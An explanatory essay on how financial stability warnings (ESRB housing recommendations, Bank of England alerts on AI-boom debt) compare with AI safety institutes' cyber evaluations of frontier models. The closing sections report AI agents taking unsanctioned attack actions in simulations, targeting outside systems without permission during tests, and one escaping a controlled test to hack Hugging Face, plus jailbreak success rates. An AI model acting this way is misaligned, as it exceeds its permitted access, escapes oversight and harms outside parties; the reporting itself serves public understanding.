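| Country | Warning / recommendation | New limits on borrowers | New capital requirements | ESRB grade |
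|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 2016 / 2022 | Binding, August 2022 | None for housing | Fully compliant |
| Belgium | 2016 / 2019 | Non-binding, January 2020 | Not requested | Largely compliant |
| Denmark | 2016 / 2019 | None | Yes | Partially compliant |
| Finland | 2016 / 2019 | Non-binding, January 2023 | Not requested | Fully compliant |
| Germany | 2019 / 2022 | None | Yes | Fully compliant |
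| Luxembourg | 2016 / 2019 | Binding, January 2021 | Not requested | Fully compliant |
| Netherlands | 2016 / 2019 | None | Yes | Largely compliant |
| Sweden | 2016 / 2019 | None | Yes | Fully compliant |

The ESRB raised both bank capital requirements and limits on borrowers with five countries. Four of them increased capital requirements without tightening limits on borrowers, and only Austria did the reverse. Politics probably explains much of this. FM Magazine's *ECB confronts housing bubble with limited tools* calls mortgage caps "deeply unpopular", and a family that cannot get a loan knows which rule stopped it, while few voters notice a bank's capital requirement. But the ESRB asked Denmark and Sweden to tighten limits on borrowers only if their own monitoring showed a need.

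Germany responded to the request for a cap on loan size with its own public warning in January 2022, in which its supervisor and financial stability committee urged banks to lend cautiously. The ESRB accepted this because the available data suggested that loans were getting smaller relative to home values. But it added that official communications were unlikely to have the same impact as even non-binding limits.

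Belgium's central bank passed the duty to act or explain on to lenders. Its October 2019 circular set thresholds for risky mortgages, allowed a share of new loans to exceed them, and required lenders to justify going above that share. Lenders with at least €1 billion of Belgian mortgages must also submit an annual report approved by their boards. The share of loans that were large relative to the home's value fell materially, though loans to landlords still exceeded the permitted share in 2021. Like the American guidance on leveraged lending, the circular was not binding, but banks knew from the start that their compliance would be checked.

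### Austria's limits and their expiry

Austria imposed the strictest limits of the eight, almost six years after its warning. The International Monetary Fund's *Technical Note on Macroprudential Policy Framework and Tools* (2026), part of a review of the country, sets out the history. In 2016 Austria's Financial Market Stability Board, which brings together the finance ministry, the central bank and the market regulator, called on banks to lend more sustainably. Lending standards did not improve, even after the board later spelled out what it expected.

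Binding rules that took effect on August 1, 2022, limited mortgages to 90 percent of the collateral's value, payments to 40 percent of the borrower's income, and loan terms to 35 years. Banks could exceed these limits on up to a fifth of their lending, but faced fines if they went over that share.

The share of new loans to owner-occupiers below the 90 percent line rose from 13 percent in mid-2020 to 85 percent in mid-2025. The IMF also puts the share above that line at more than 60 percent in 2020, which leaves up to 27 percent of loans in neither group. Even if all of those were below the line, the share below it would have risen from about 40 to 85 percent.

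The rules may not explain all of the improvement, because interest rates rose sharply in the same period. Under the 40 percent rule, a household with €4,000 a month after tax can pay €1,600 a month. Over 35 years that repays a loan of about €483,000 at 2 percent interest, but only about €361,000 at 4 percent. Higher rates therefore shrink loans with or without a cap on their size. In Germany, which had no such cap, the average loan fell from 83 percent of the home's value in 2019 to 73 percent in late 2022, according to data from one credit broker.

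Austria's rules also came too late to restrain the boom. Inflation-adjusted house prices peaked in early 2022 at nearly 70 percent above their 2010 level, compared with 18 percent in the euro area as a whole. Limits on new loans also do not reduce the debts that households already have.

The rules then expired on June 30, 2025. The law allowed an extension only if systemic risk was still elevated, and the central bank had concluded that it was not, partly because the rules had worked. Their success made them look unnecessary, as can happen with a warning that people heed. The regulator kept similar limits as guidelines, and the IMF wants Austria to change the law to allow binding ones as a precaution.

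### Denmark's delay

Denmark received its warning in 2016 and its recommendation in 2019. It decided in December 2021 to raise its countercyclical capital buffer from 1 to 2 percent, and in March 2022 to raise it to 2.5 percent. It also received full marks for monitoring household debt. Danish households owed 241 percent of their income in 2021, the highest ratio in Europe, and interest-only loans made up 47 percent of mortgage debt. More than half of new lending went to borrowers who owed over four times their income.

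The ESRB had asked Denmark to tighten limits on borrowers if monitoring turned up problems like these, and to raise the minimum down payment if houses became more overvalued. Denmark did neither. Its report was due on October 31, 2022, the day before a general election, and the authorities gave no answer on these points because a caretaker government was in office. They added nothing when the assessors discussed the findings with them in March 2023.

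At their last opportunity, they listed measures from 2014, 2015, 2016 and 2018 and pointed out that house prices were falling. The ESRB rejected both arguments. The measures were older than the recommendation, so the ESRB had already seen their effects when it asked for more, and prices had fallen only after the period under review.

Delay can strengthen the second argument. A government that waits until the market is falling may have a good reason not to tighten mortgage limits, because tightening them then can deepen the fall. Denmark did issue guidelines in 2018, after the 2016 warning, that steered heavily indebted owners away from the riskiest interest-only loans. A report on compliance with the 2019 recommendation could not count these guidelines because they predated it.

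Sweden also left its limits on borrowers unchanged, and the ESRB accepted its explanation. The Swedish supervisor had tested new borrowers' finances against current conditions and estimated that roughly 5 percent could have expenses above their income by late 2023. It argued that most could still afford their loans. The assessors could check that argument against data, whereas Denmark's list of older measures was irrelevant to whether borrowers were safe in 2022.

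### A good grade for a refusal

The Dutch government openly refused the ESRB's request to lower the maximum mortgage, which was 100 percent of the home's value. The governing parties' coalition agreement ruled out a lower limit because it could make it harder for first-time buyers to enter the market. Dutch officials understood the warning and did not dispute the ESRB's conclusions about financial stability. A clearer warning would not have changed the decision, because the government gave priority to first-time buyers.

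The Netherlands was still graded "largely compliant", and the scoring method explains how. The content of a country's response counts for three quarters of the score on each item, and proportionality and reporting for an eighth each. Full action scores 1, and so does well-explained inaction. Poorly explained inaction scores 0. The Dutch refusal scored 0 for content and proportionality but 1 for reporting, which gives 0.125. The Netherlands earned full marks for raising capital requirements and for reforming taxes and housing supply, and the three items had equal weight:

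(0.125 + 1 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.71

Any score from 0.65 up to 0.90 counts as "largely compliant". Germany and Austria each left three of their six items undone, but the assessors accepted their explanations and rated both countries "fully compliant". In the same report, the ESRB notes that it had found German policy only partially adequate in a separate 2023 review of housing risk.

A high grade therefore means that a government acted or gave good reasons for not acting, but it is weak evidence that the danger has shrunk. The assessors also come from the authorities that the ESRB addresses. Nobody grades their own authority, but the team for Germany and Austria included officials from the Netherlands and Luxembourg, which had been graded the year before. These officials may have been inclined to be lenient, though the blunt verdict on Denmark suggests that such teams are not always lenient.

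### Plans that were already under way

A government acting after a warning is weak evidence that the warning caused it to act. Austria's stability board began discussing new mortgage rules in 2015, the year before the ESRB's warning. It planned to introduce them in 2020, but the pandemic delayed them. The ESRB adopted its recommendation in December 2021, and the Austrian board called for binding rules the following March. The recommendation may have revived the stalled plan, but the IMF attributes the decision to risks that accelerated in 2020 and 2021, and the IMF's history of the rules does not mention the ESRB.

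Luxembourg is a similar case. Delano, a Luxembourg news outlet, reported that a legal framework for mortgage limits had already been proposed but not adopted when the ESRB recommended one in 2019. The limits followed in January 2021. Belgium's circular appeared four months after the ESRB adopted its recommendation and one month after the ESRB published it. This speed suggests that much of the work was already done.

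In all three countries, the ESRB seems to have pushed in a direction that national officials already favored. Its pressure can still matter, because a central banker who wants an unpopular rule can tell the finance minister that the ESRB has asked for it and that a refusal will have to be justified in writing. The governments of Denmark and the Netherlands, which did not want tighter limits, responded to the same duty only with explanations.

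Comparing warned countries with the rest would not show whether warnings work, because the ESRB chooses countries where risks are high and policy looks too weak. Warnings could look more effective than they are because governments with overheated housing markets have more reason to act anyway, or less effective because governments that have done too little may be especially reluctant to act. A fairer comparison would be between countries that only just qualified for a warning and countries that only just avoided one, but with 18 warnings in total, there would be very few of either.

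### Central banks with and without powers

National central banks also differ in whether anyone can act on their reports. Londono and colleagues (2024) studied 24 of them and found that communication is associated with less deterioration in financial conditions where the central bank sits on a committee with more powers.

In the 2021 draft, Londono and colleagues scored each report from 2005 to 2019 with a sentiment index based on word counts. They also recorded whether each central bank belonged to a financial stability committee with other authorities, whether that committee had a formal legal basis, whether it could use policy tools, and whether the central bank supervised banks.

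Their main measure of the credit cycle was the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between a country's private debt relative to its economy and the long-run trend of that ratio. If debt is 160 percent of GDP and the trend is 150 percent, the gap is 10 points. A large gap suggests that borrowing has run ahead of the economy. In simplified form, they estimated

gap a year later = (β₁ + β₂ × D) × sentiment + other factors

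where D is 1 if the central bank has the feature in question and 0 if not. A higher sentiment score means a gloomier report. β₁ measures how the gap moves after a gloomier report from a central bank without the feature, and β₂ measures how much that differs for a central bank with it.

Across all the central banks, sentiment had no clear relation to the later gap. But β₂ was negative and statistically significant for each of the four features, so gloomier reports from central banks with these features were followed by smaller gaps than gloomier reports from the others. Results for other measures were less consistent. For credit growth, for example, the difference was significant for committee members but not for central banks that supervised banks.

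The economists also looked at turning points, defined as peaks in the gap followed by at least a year of decline. For central banks with none of the four features, when a report was 1 percent gloomier, the chance of a turning point was between 0.21 and 0.26 percent higher. In the draft's words, these central banks often "cry wolf" and the "wolf actually comes". Where the central bank sat on a committee with policy tools, a gloomier report was associated with a lower probability of a turning point.

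The warnings from the central banks with the least power contained real information, but the downturn often followed anyway. A central bank without tools may also sound more alarmed because it has to attract the attention of the agencies that have them. After bad financial news, central banks that belonged to committees published calmer reports than those that didn't. Committees that had tools tended to tighten them after the reports became gloomier.

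Austria fits neither group neatly. Its central bank has a seat on the stability board, but the IMF thinks the finance ministry and the fiscal council have a disproportionate share of the votes and wants the central bank to have more. When Austria introduced its mortgage limits in 2022, the central bank's reports were neutral in tone about household debt and housing, according to Martin and colleagues. In Czechia and Slovakia, by contrast, new limits coincided to some extent with growing concern in the central banks' reports.

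### Words, powers and the credit cycle

Londono and colleagues could not assign powers at random, and a country that gives its central bank a seat on a strong committee may also have better supervisors and a government more willing to act. The economists controlled for stable differences between countries and for growth, inflation and unemployment, and found that central bank independence and transparency did not explain the main result. But many countries strengthened their arrangements after the 2008 crisis, when lenders and borrowers were often cutting back anyway. Debt could therefore fall after a pessimistic report from a new committee member without the report or the committee having caused it.

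Reports also change with the conditions they are supposed to affect. Suppose a housing market overheats. The central bank's next report is gloomier, the committee caps mortgages at the same time, and credit slows within a year. A researcher would find that the gloomy report preceded the slowdown even if nobody had read it.

Turning points are also an imperfect stand-in for crises. Over 60 quarters, the draft counts nine each in Hong Kong and Singapore and none in Germany. When the economists added the existing credit gap and the burden of debt payments to the turning-point test, they lost half the sample. Gloomier reports from committee members were then associated with a higher probability of a turning point. The economists advise caution about that result because so much data was missing, but it shows that the finding about turning points is fragile.

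To separate the effect of the words from the effect of the powers, researchers would need to study central banks that sat on strong committees and published gloomy reports while the committee left its rules unchanged. If credit still slowed more than it did elsewhere, lenders were probably responding to the reports or to the threat that new rules would follow.

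## Central bank warnings about the AI investment boom

The Bank of England's recent record comes close to that case. Its Financial Policy Committee has power over bank capital and has published increasingly worried assessments of the AI investment boom since the autumn of 2025, but it kept its countercyclical capital buffer at 2 percent through early November 2026. The match is imperfect because the committee has also moved to lower other capital requirements.

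### From share prices to debt

The first warning, about share prices, came in the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025*, published on October 8. The committee wrote that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and that share prices looked stretched, particularly for technology companies focused on AI. Five companies made up nearly 30 percent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, which was the largest share any five had held in 50 years. American shares were about as expensive relative to past earnings as at the peak of the dot-com bubble, though still cheaper than they had been then relative to the next year's expected earnings.

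Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, made the same comparison in a speech that day. She said valuations were heading toward the levels of the internet boom 25 years earlier and that a sharp correction could drag down world growth. She was especially concerned about developing countries, while the Bank's concern was the cost of finance in Britain. Because both warnings came on the same day, an event study could not separate their effects.

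By December 2, 2025, the Bank of England was examining how companies were paying for the boom. It cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. One financing vehicle had already issued $27.3 billion of bonds to build a single data center for Meta.

Debt matters because it spreads losses from shareholders to lenders. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion and turns out to be worth $6 billion. If shareholders paid for all of it, they lose $4 billion and the damage may stop there. If they paid $2 billion and borrowed $8 billion, they lose everything they put in and their lenders lose $2 billion. A lender that has itself borrowed may then have trouble repaying. In December the Bank still thought severe consequences for the whole financial system were unlikely in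 the near term, because companies had so far paid for AI mainly with their own cash and shareholders' money.

That reassurance had weakened by the July 2026 report, in which the Bank of England wrote that the debt was still modest but that risks were "growing rapidly". When the December report came out, analysts expected the hyperscalers, the technology firms that build the largest data centers, to invest less than $600 billion in 2028. By July, analysts expected them to invest more than $1 trillion. These firms accounted for 3 percent of outstanding investment-grade dollar debt at the end of 2025, but for more than 15 percent of new issues in the first months of 2026.

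### Links between firms and several risks at once

The July report also covered links between AI companies. In a circular arrangement, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, but if the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both a customer and its investment. Some borrowing also takes place through separate vehicles backed by leases and guarantees, which makes it hard to tell who would bear a loss.

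By November 26, 2026, the Bank of England was calling the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It expected the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025 and about 8 percent of all investment-grade corporate bonds, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It put their total debts and commitments at more than $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that this total includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as debt.

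Faisal (2026) points out in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that the $4 trillion is not an estimate of losses. It covers six companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX. The July report counted five hyperscalers, leaving out SpaceX, and the December report named only four, leaving out Oracle as well. Some of the growth between reports may therefore come from counting more companies.

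The main message in November was that several vulnerabilities had become more likely to cause trouble at the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that a crash in AI shares and trouble in government bond markets each have a 10 percent chance of happening in a given year. If they are unrelated, the chance of both is 1 percent. If a crash raises the chance of bond trouble to 50 percent, the chance of both is 5 percent, even though the overall chance of each is still 10 percent.

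The Bank had tested only part of this. In a scenario in the July report, American shares fell by 45 percent over six quarters, companies' borrowing costs rose by 3.5 percentage points relative to safe debt, and British output fell by 2.2 percent. British banks had already passed stress tests covering an economic shock of this size. But government bond markets kept working in the scenario, and the Bank conceded that the consequences could have been worse otherwise.

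Here the Bank did better than in 2007, when it described most of the ingredients of the crisis but not how they would combine. But it gave no probability for a correction in any of these reports. Dina (2026) reports in *‘Not everybody always wins’* that when the BBC asked Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, about an AI bubble, he answered, "You could see some correction of asset prices at some point". Almost nothing could prove that statement wrong, so it gives investors little help in deciding when to act.

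### What happened after each warning

Investors kept buying. The S&P 500 rose by about 10 percent between the December and July reports, and the Bank noted that the market had "easily absorbed" the hyperscalers' bonds. *İngiltere Merkez Bankası’ndan AI ve borç uyarısı* (Oral, 2026) reports that the Bank warned in September 2026 about the combination of AI debt and high share prices. Seven weeks after the warning, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026).

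| Warning | Main concern | Share prices afterwards | AI borrowing afterwards | Large share sales afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 8, 2025 | Share prices | Some large AI shares had fallen by late November | Heavy bond issuance in the second half of 2025 | – |
| December 2, 2025 | Growing debt | S&P 500 up about 10% by late June | Hyperscalers issued more bonds by late June than in all of 2025 | Alphabet, just under $85 billion; SpaceX, the largest first sale of shares up to then |
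| July 2026 | Debt, links between firms, hedge funds' borrowing | Repeated swings | About $450 billion of AI-related debt worldwide by early September, more than double the 2025 total | – |
| September 30, 2026 | Debt combined with high share prices | Companies in the Nasdaq index lost over $4 trillion in the week of November 16, then partly recovered | Hyperscalers' bonds forecast to exceed $305 billion in 2026 | Anthropic, about $81 billion on November 19 |
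| November 26, 2026 | Several risks striking together | Too early to judge | Bank expects financing needs to rise further in 2027 | – |

The $450 billion figure covers AI-related debt of all kinds for part of the year, while the $305 billion figure covers only the hyperscalers' bonds for the whole year.

In July the Bank asked market participants to understand the size, concentration and interconnections of their exposures. It had not told anyone to sell shares or stop lending, so the table does not show that its warnings were ignored. A fund could do what the Bank asked and still buy Alphabet's bonds, most likely because it had checked that Alphabet could repay them.

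The share sales by Alphabet and Anthropic may even help financial stability. The Bank wrote in July that paying for AI with new shares could do so because it preserves companies' capacity to borrow. If a company raises $50 billion by selling shares instead of bonds, lenders have $50 billion less at risk. The sales show that investors still wanted AI shares, but they are poor evidence that companies ignored the warnings about debt.

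Higher share prices can also reflect better earnings. If a share costs $100 and earns $4 a year, it trades at 25 times earnings. If the price then rises by 10 percent and earnings by 15 percent, it trades at about 24 times earnings, which makes it slightly cheaper relative to earnings. The Bank attributed part of the rise in the first half of 2026 to good earnings, but added that shares had still become more expensive by some measures.

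Many investors were already worried. Robinson (2025), in *BOE FPC Highlights Risks From Tech Equities Overvaluation*, reports a Bank survey in which 46 percent of market participants cited the risk of a drop in market liquidity, up 13 percentage points in six months. Lenders were also treating some AI companies differently before the Bank began to emphasize debt. Between July and late November 2025, the annual cost of insuring $100 million of Oracle's debt rose from less than $400,000 to about $1.2 million, while the average for investment-grade American companies barely changed. Investors evidently noticed the danger at Oracle, but most probably didn't learn of it from the central bank.

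The biggest gap in the evidence is what would have happened without the warnings. Companies might still have borrowed $305 billion, or they might have borrowed $350 billion on looser terms. The fall in November came before that month's report, so the report cannot have caused it. It also came more than a year after the first warning, so it does little to show that the warning was well timed.

### From a condition to a forecast

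In the October 2025 record, the committee gave a conditional warning that share prices were exposed "should expectations around the impact of AI become less optimistic". It called the outlook for valuations uncertain, with risks in both directions, and judged that British banks could keep supporting households and businesses even if conditions became much worse than expected.

Reuters' *Markets face 'sharp correction' if mood sours on AI or Fed freedom* (2025) kept the Bank of England's condition, which shows that it fits in a headline. Bloomberg Government's *BOE Says Soaring AI Valuations Risk Sharp Market Correction* (2025) dropped the "if" but still described a risk. Other headlines turned the warning into a prediction, including Computing's *AI bubble heading for 'market correction' warns Bank of England* and Greenberg's *Bank of England Warns of "Sharp Market Correction" As AI Bubble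 Ready to Burst*, which went further by presenting the burst as imminent. O'Donnell (2025), in *Bank of England warning*, told GB News readers that markets were "due" a correction.

The Bank's committee used the word "bubble" only for the dot-com years, in one case to point out that shares were cheaper relative to expected earnings than they had been then. Fortune (2025) nevertheless wrote that the Bank was throwing around "the B-word".

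Readers of the stronger headlines would have expected a crash soon. When the S&P 500 instead rose over the following months, they had reason to count the warning as a false alarm, although the Bank had never made that forecast. Issuers of warnings can thus lose credibility over claims that appeared only in headlines. However, these few examples cannot show how common each kind of headline was.

News stories in July 2026 differed in where they placed the reassurance. AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (2026) reported within the first few paragraphs that lenders and consumers were still "resilient", while Sky News' *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence* (2026) put this in the last sentence. The Bank itself opened its November summary with the dangers, then added that spillovers between markets had been limited and that the financial system "has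 been resilient". In April 2007 it had put the reassurance first. The newer order suits a warning better, but hurried readers are more likely to miss the reassurance.

News coverage did not always lead with AI. City AM's *Bank of England sounds alarm on leveraged hedge fund bond bets*, about the December report, opened with hedge funds and discussed AI debt later. Because each editor chose which risk to emphasize, readers could easily miss that the warnings about AI had shifted from share prices to debt.

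### Lower capital requirements alongside the warnings

In December 2025, on the same day that the committee warned about fast-growing AI debt, it lowered its benchmark for the capital the banking system needs from about 14 to about 13 percent of risk-weighted assets. For a bank with £100 billion of such assets, that lowers the benchmark from about £14 billion of capital to about £13 billion.

The committee's reasons had little to do with AI. The average risk weight on banks' assets had fallen since 2015, some banks had become less important to the financial system, and methods of measuring risk had improved. The committee hoped banks would be more confident about using their capital to lend. It left the countercyclical buffer unchanged because the buffer is meant to cover losses on lending in Britain, where households and companies had relatively little debt, while most of the AI boom was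 taking place abroad.

In July 2026 the committee also proposed easing the leverage ratio requirement. This ratio compares a bank's capital with its total exposures, without adjusting for how risky they are. Large banks would need about £2 billion less capital for every £1 trillion of exposures, a reduction of 0.2 percentage points. The main aim was to correct a side effect of a 2019 decision, which had raised leverage requirements most for banks that lend mainly in Britain.

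This change is harder to reconcile with the warnings. The committee wrote in the same report that the leverage ratio may be especially useful for guarding against mistakes in measuring the risk of complex and opaque lending, and it was describing AI debt in much the same words. It also reported that hedge funds' borrowing from banks to buy shares had risen by about 40 percent in a year. The committee promised further analysis before completing the change.

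The committee's members disagreed about the drawbacks. At a hearing on July 14, transcribed in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the MP John Glen pointed out that only "most" of them had judged that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Stephen Blyth, an external member, explained the concern that lower requirements could lead some banks to finance more borrowing in markets. Randall Kroszner, also an external member, thought 0.2 percentage points was too little to matter. Bailey preferred to deal with hedge funds through market rules, such as limits on how much they can borrow against a bond.

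Critics faulted the policy from both sides. Blyth said academics and bank analysts had told the Bank that capital should be higher, while Bailey said many banks still thought 13 percent was too high. Some banks had told MPs that they had to hold 1.9 percentage points more capital than American rivals. Another MP, Chris Coghlan, recalled that banks had also asked for looser rules before 2008. Bailey agreed that memories of the crisis were fading but said this was no reason to relax standards. He thought the banks were resilient and profitable enough to fund more lending from their earnings.

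In November the Bank of England again warned about AI debt while announcing lower capital requirements that could make room for £175 billion of lending, according to Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026).

The warnings and the capital decisions are consistent, because a danger can grow while banks have more protection against it than they need. But a bank's credit committee could reasonably infer from those decisions that the Bank was not very alarmed about AI debt. Nobody appears to have measured whether lenders did so. The Bank could have made this inference less likely by stating how large banks' exposure to AI companies would have to become before it raised capital requirements again.

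### Signs that lenders had responded

The terms of AI lending would be better evidence of a warning's effect than the volume of lending. Suppose that AI companies pay 0.6 percentage points more than the government to borrow before a warning and 0.9 points more afterwards, while the premium for other companies with the same credit rating rises from 0.5 to 0.55 points. The AI companies' premium has risen by 0.25 points more than the others', which general market conditions do not explain. The warning might not be the cause, because a large supply of new bonds can also raise borrowing costs. Researchers would need to check whether the gap widened soon after publication and whether lenders also asked for shorter loans or stronger guarantees.

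The Bank reported in November that hedge funds' net borrowing against British government bonds had declined somewhat since July. The funds may have cut back because of the Bank's repeated warnings about this market, or because higher interest rates and losses elsewhere forced them to. To find out, supervisors could ask the funds when they decided to borrow less and what they had read by then.

The Bank asked firms to know their exposures, so the most direct test would be to check whether they do. Supervisors could ask each large bank for its total exposure to a list of AI companies, including loans to funds that lend to them, and repeat the exercise a year later. If banks answered faster and found fewer exposures they had overlooked the second time, they had probably acted on the request, even if they had not sold any bonds.

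## Warnings from AI safety institutes so far

The Bank of England can raise banks' capital requirements if it decides its warnings are not enough. Government AI institutes have no comparable power. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organization inside a government department, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. Neither can order a company to delay, change or withdraw a model.

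### Publications, powers and access

The institutes' best-known publications report tests of individual named AI models, much like the bank-by-bank results of a stress test. AISI also publishes a Frontier AI Trends Report, which follows capabilities across many models and is closer to an FSR. The International AI Safety Report is broader still. In it, more than 100 experts review the research on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work.

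AISI needed the companies' help to do its most important tests. It had early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. It also worked with a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra that had its cyber safeguards turned off, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Those safeguards are meant to stop customers from using the model for attacks, so an outsider testing the public version would learn less about what the underlying model can do.

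All 19 of the largest American bank holding companies went through the 2009 stress test, but an AI company can decline to take part. By December 2026, AISI had run its hardest network test only on OpenAI models, and its post on the results mentions testing other companies' models only as a future plan. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI's models are more dangerous than their rivals or were simply tested first. A company that cooperates may get bad headlines that a rival avoids by refusing. But an official finding that a model is exceptionally good at hacking also advertises its abilities, so it is hard to say whether publishing such findings makes companies more or less willing to take part.

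Sixteen AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). They pledged to test their models by attacking them, protect the models' weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) and publish plans for managing severe risks. The commitments are voluntary, and neither institute can punish a company for breaking them.

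Governments have more power than their AI safety institutes. The US administration tightly controlled the rollout of Mythos and at one point restricted access to US nationals, according to a Reuters report cited in Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*. An institute could therefore have its largest effect by advising officials who can act, much as a central bank can use its analysis to persuade a committee that sets capital rules. Outsiders can rarely observe this effect because the advice is private.

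Some people proposed going further in the second half of 2026. The National (2026) reports that more than 1,300 technology employees signed an open letter warning that the world lacks the tools to pace frontier AI deliberately. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, asked governments to support the safe release of new models. If a government did this by making an institute's test a condition of release, companies could no longer decline testing, and a bad result would have consequences. If it only encouraged more testing, the institute would still need the company's permission.

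### The British cyber tests

AISI tests hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, an imitation of a small company's network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

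*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) covers a second round of tests in May. By December, AISI had built Zero Energy, a better-protected network with no planted way in.

| Published | Model | Test network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower, with industrial controls | None |
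| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts each is a small sample for comparing the two versions of Mythos on The Last Ones. Nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, and if the versions were equally able, the newer one would get six or more of those nine successes by chance almost one time in five. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which is better evidence of progress in May. The December result is much firmer, because a model that succeeded three times in four would succeed twelve times in a row only about 3 percent of the time.

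None of these networks had defenders watching for intruders. AISI wrote in April that it could not say for sure whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems. Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks, and a configuration error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

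AISI has also tested what models tend to do, in addition to what they can do. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned attack actions in simulated exercises more often than two earlier OpenAI models (AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026)). Another AI system simulated everything around the model, so no real computer was at risk. AISI had reason to be careful, because models had already targeted outside systems without permission during tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI itself, according to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*.

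### From good habits to patching within hours

In April, AISI advised organizations in general to follow what it called cybersecurity basics, such as installing updates regularly, controlling access and keeping logs. The advice was sound, but it would have applied equally a year earlier, and it set no new deadline for companies already behind on their updates.

The December request was sharper. It came from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defense agency, which published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* on the same day as AISI's results. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC asked technical teams to take systems off the internet where possible, install security patches on the rest "within hours (rather than days)", and replace or disconnect old systems that they could not patch or monitor. It added that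 any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

The NCSC also expects models whose weights anyone can download to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027, because they trail the best models by about four to six months. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so at the short end of that range, organizations would have about fifteen weeks from the NCSC's post to prepare. Northern Rock had the same amount of time between the Bank of England's last report and the closure of its funding markets. Removing a forgotten server from the internet is much faster than replacing tens of billions of pounds of borrowing, though replacing a hospital's old records system may not be.

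The NCSC was also more open about likelihood than the Bank of England usually is, though like the Bank it gave no percentage. It said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks, especially those that fall short of official security standards. It also wrote that the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organization, and that such attacks would probably be detectable.

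### Five hours in the headlines

Journalists reported the same facts about the April test in nearly opposite ways. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* led with the model's success, but its headline included the important condition that the networks were weakly defended. Quinn, on the Scottish technology site Digit, wrote that it was still unclear whether Mythos was the threat Anthropic claimed, and emphasized what AISI had been unable to determine.

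In December several headlines focused on speed. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, used the same five-hour figure as Constantin, which comes from the fastest of twelve runs. The median was 15.4 hours, nearly three times as long. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, avoided this by emphasizing that AISI's new test had failed to stop the models even once. Five hours and fifteen hours are both alarming, so the exaggeration probably did little harm. It matters more that the safeguards were off, which Constantin stated directly below the headline.

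### What developers, regulators and defenders did

OpenAI took strong precautions with the Astra models, but AISI's December results cannot have caused them. The company has a "Critical" category for models that can carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected systems without human help. While GPT-6 Astra was still in preparation, OpenAI wrote that its own preliminary tests could not rule this level out. It assigned the rating to GPT-6.2 Astra at launch, two weeks before AISI published results that supported the decision.

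In a separate post, OpenAI says it strengthened Astra's safeguards before release. In OpenAI's own tests, 8.5 percent of attempts to trick Astra into helping with cyberattacks succeeded, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is an improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59 percent of the time, which is why OpenAI also monitors accounts.

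An accident in July 2026 is a more likely cause of these precautions. An OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The National reports that OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot". AISI may also have influenced OpenAI, since it tested both Astra models before release and could have shared its findings privately. No public evidence shows whether OpenAI changed a safeguard because of those findings.

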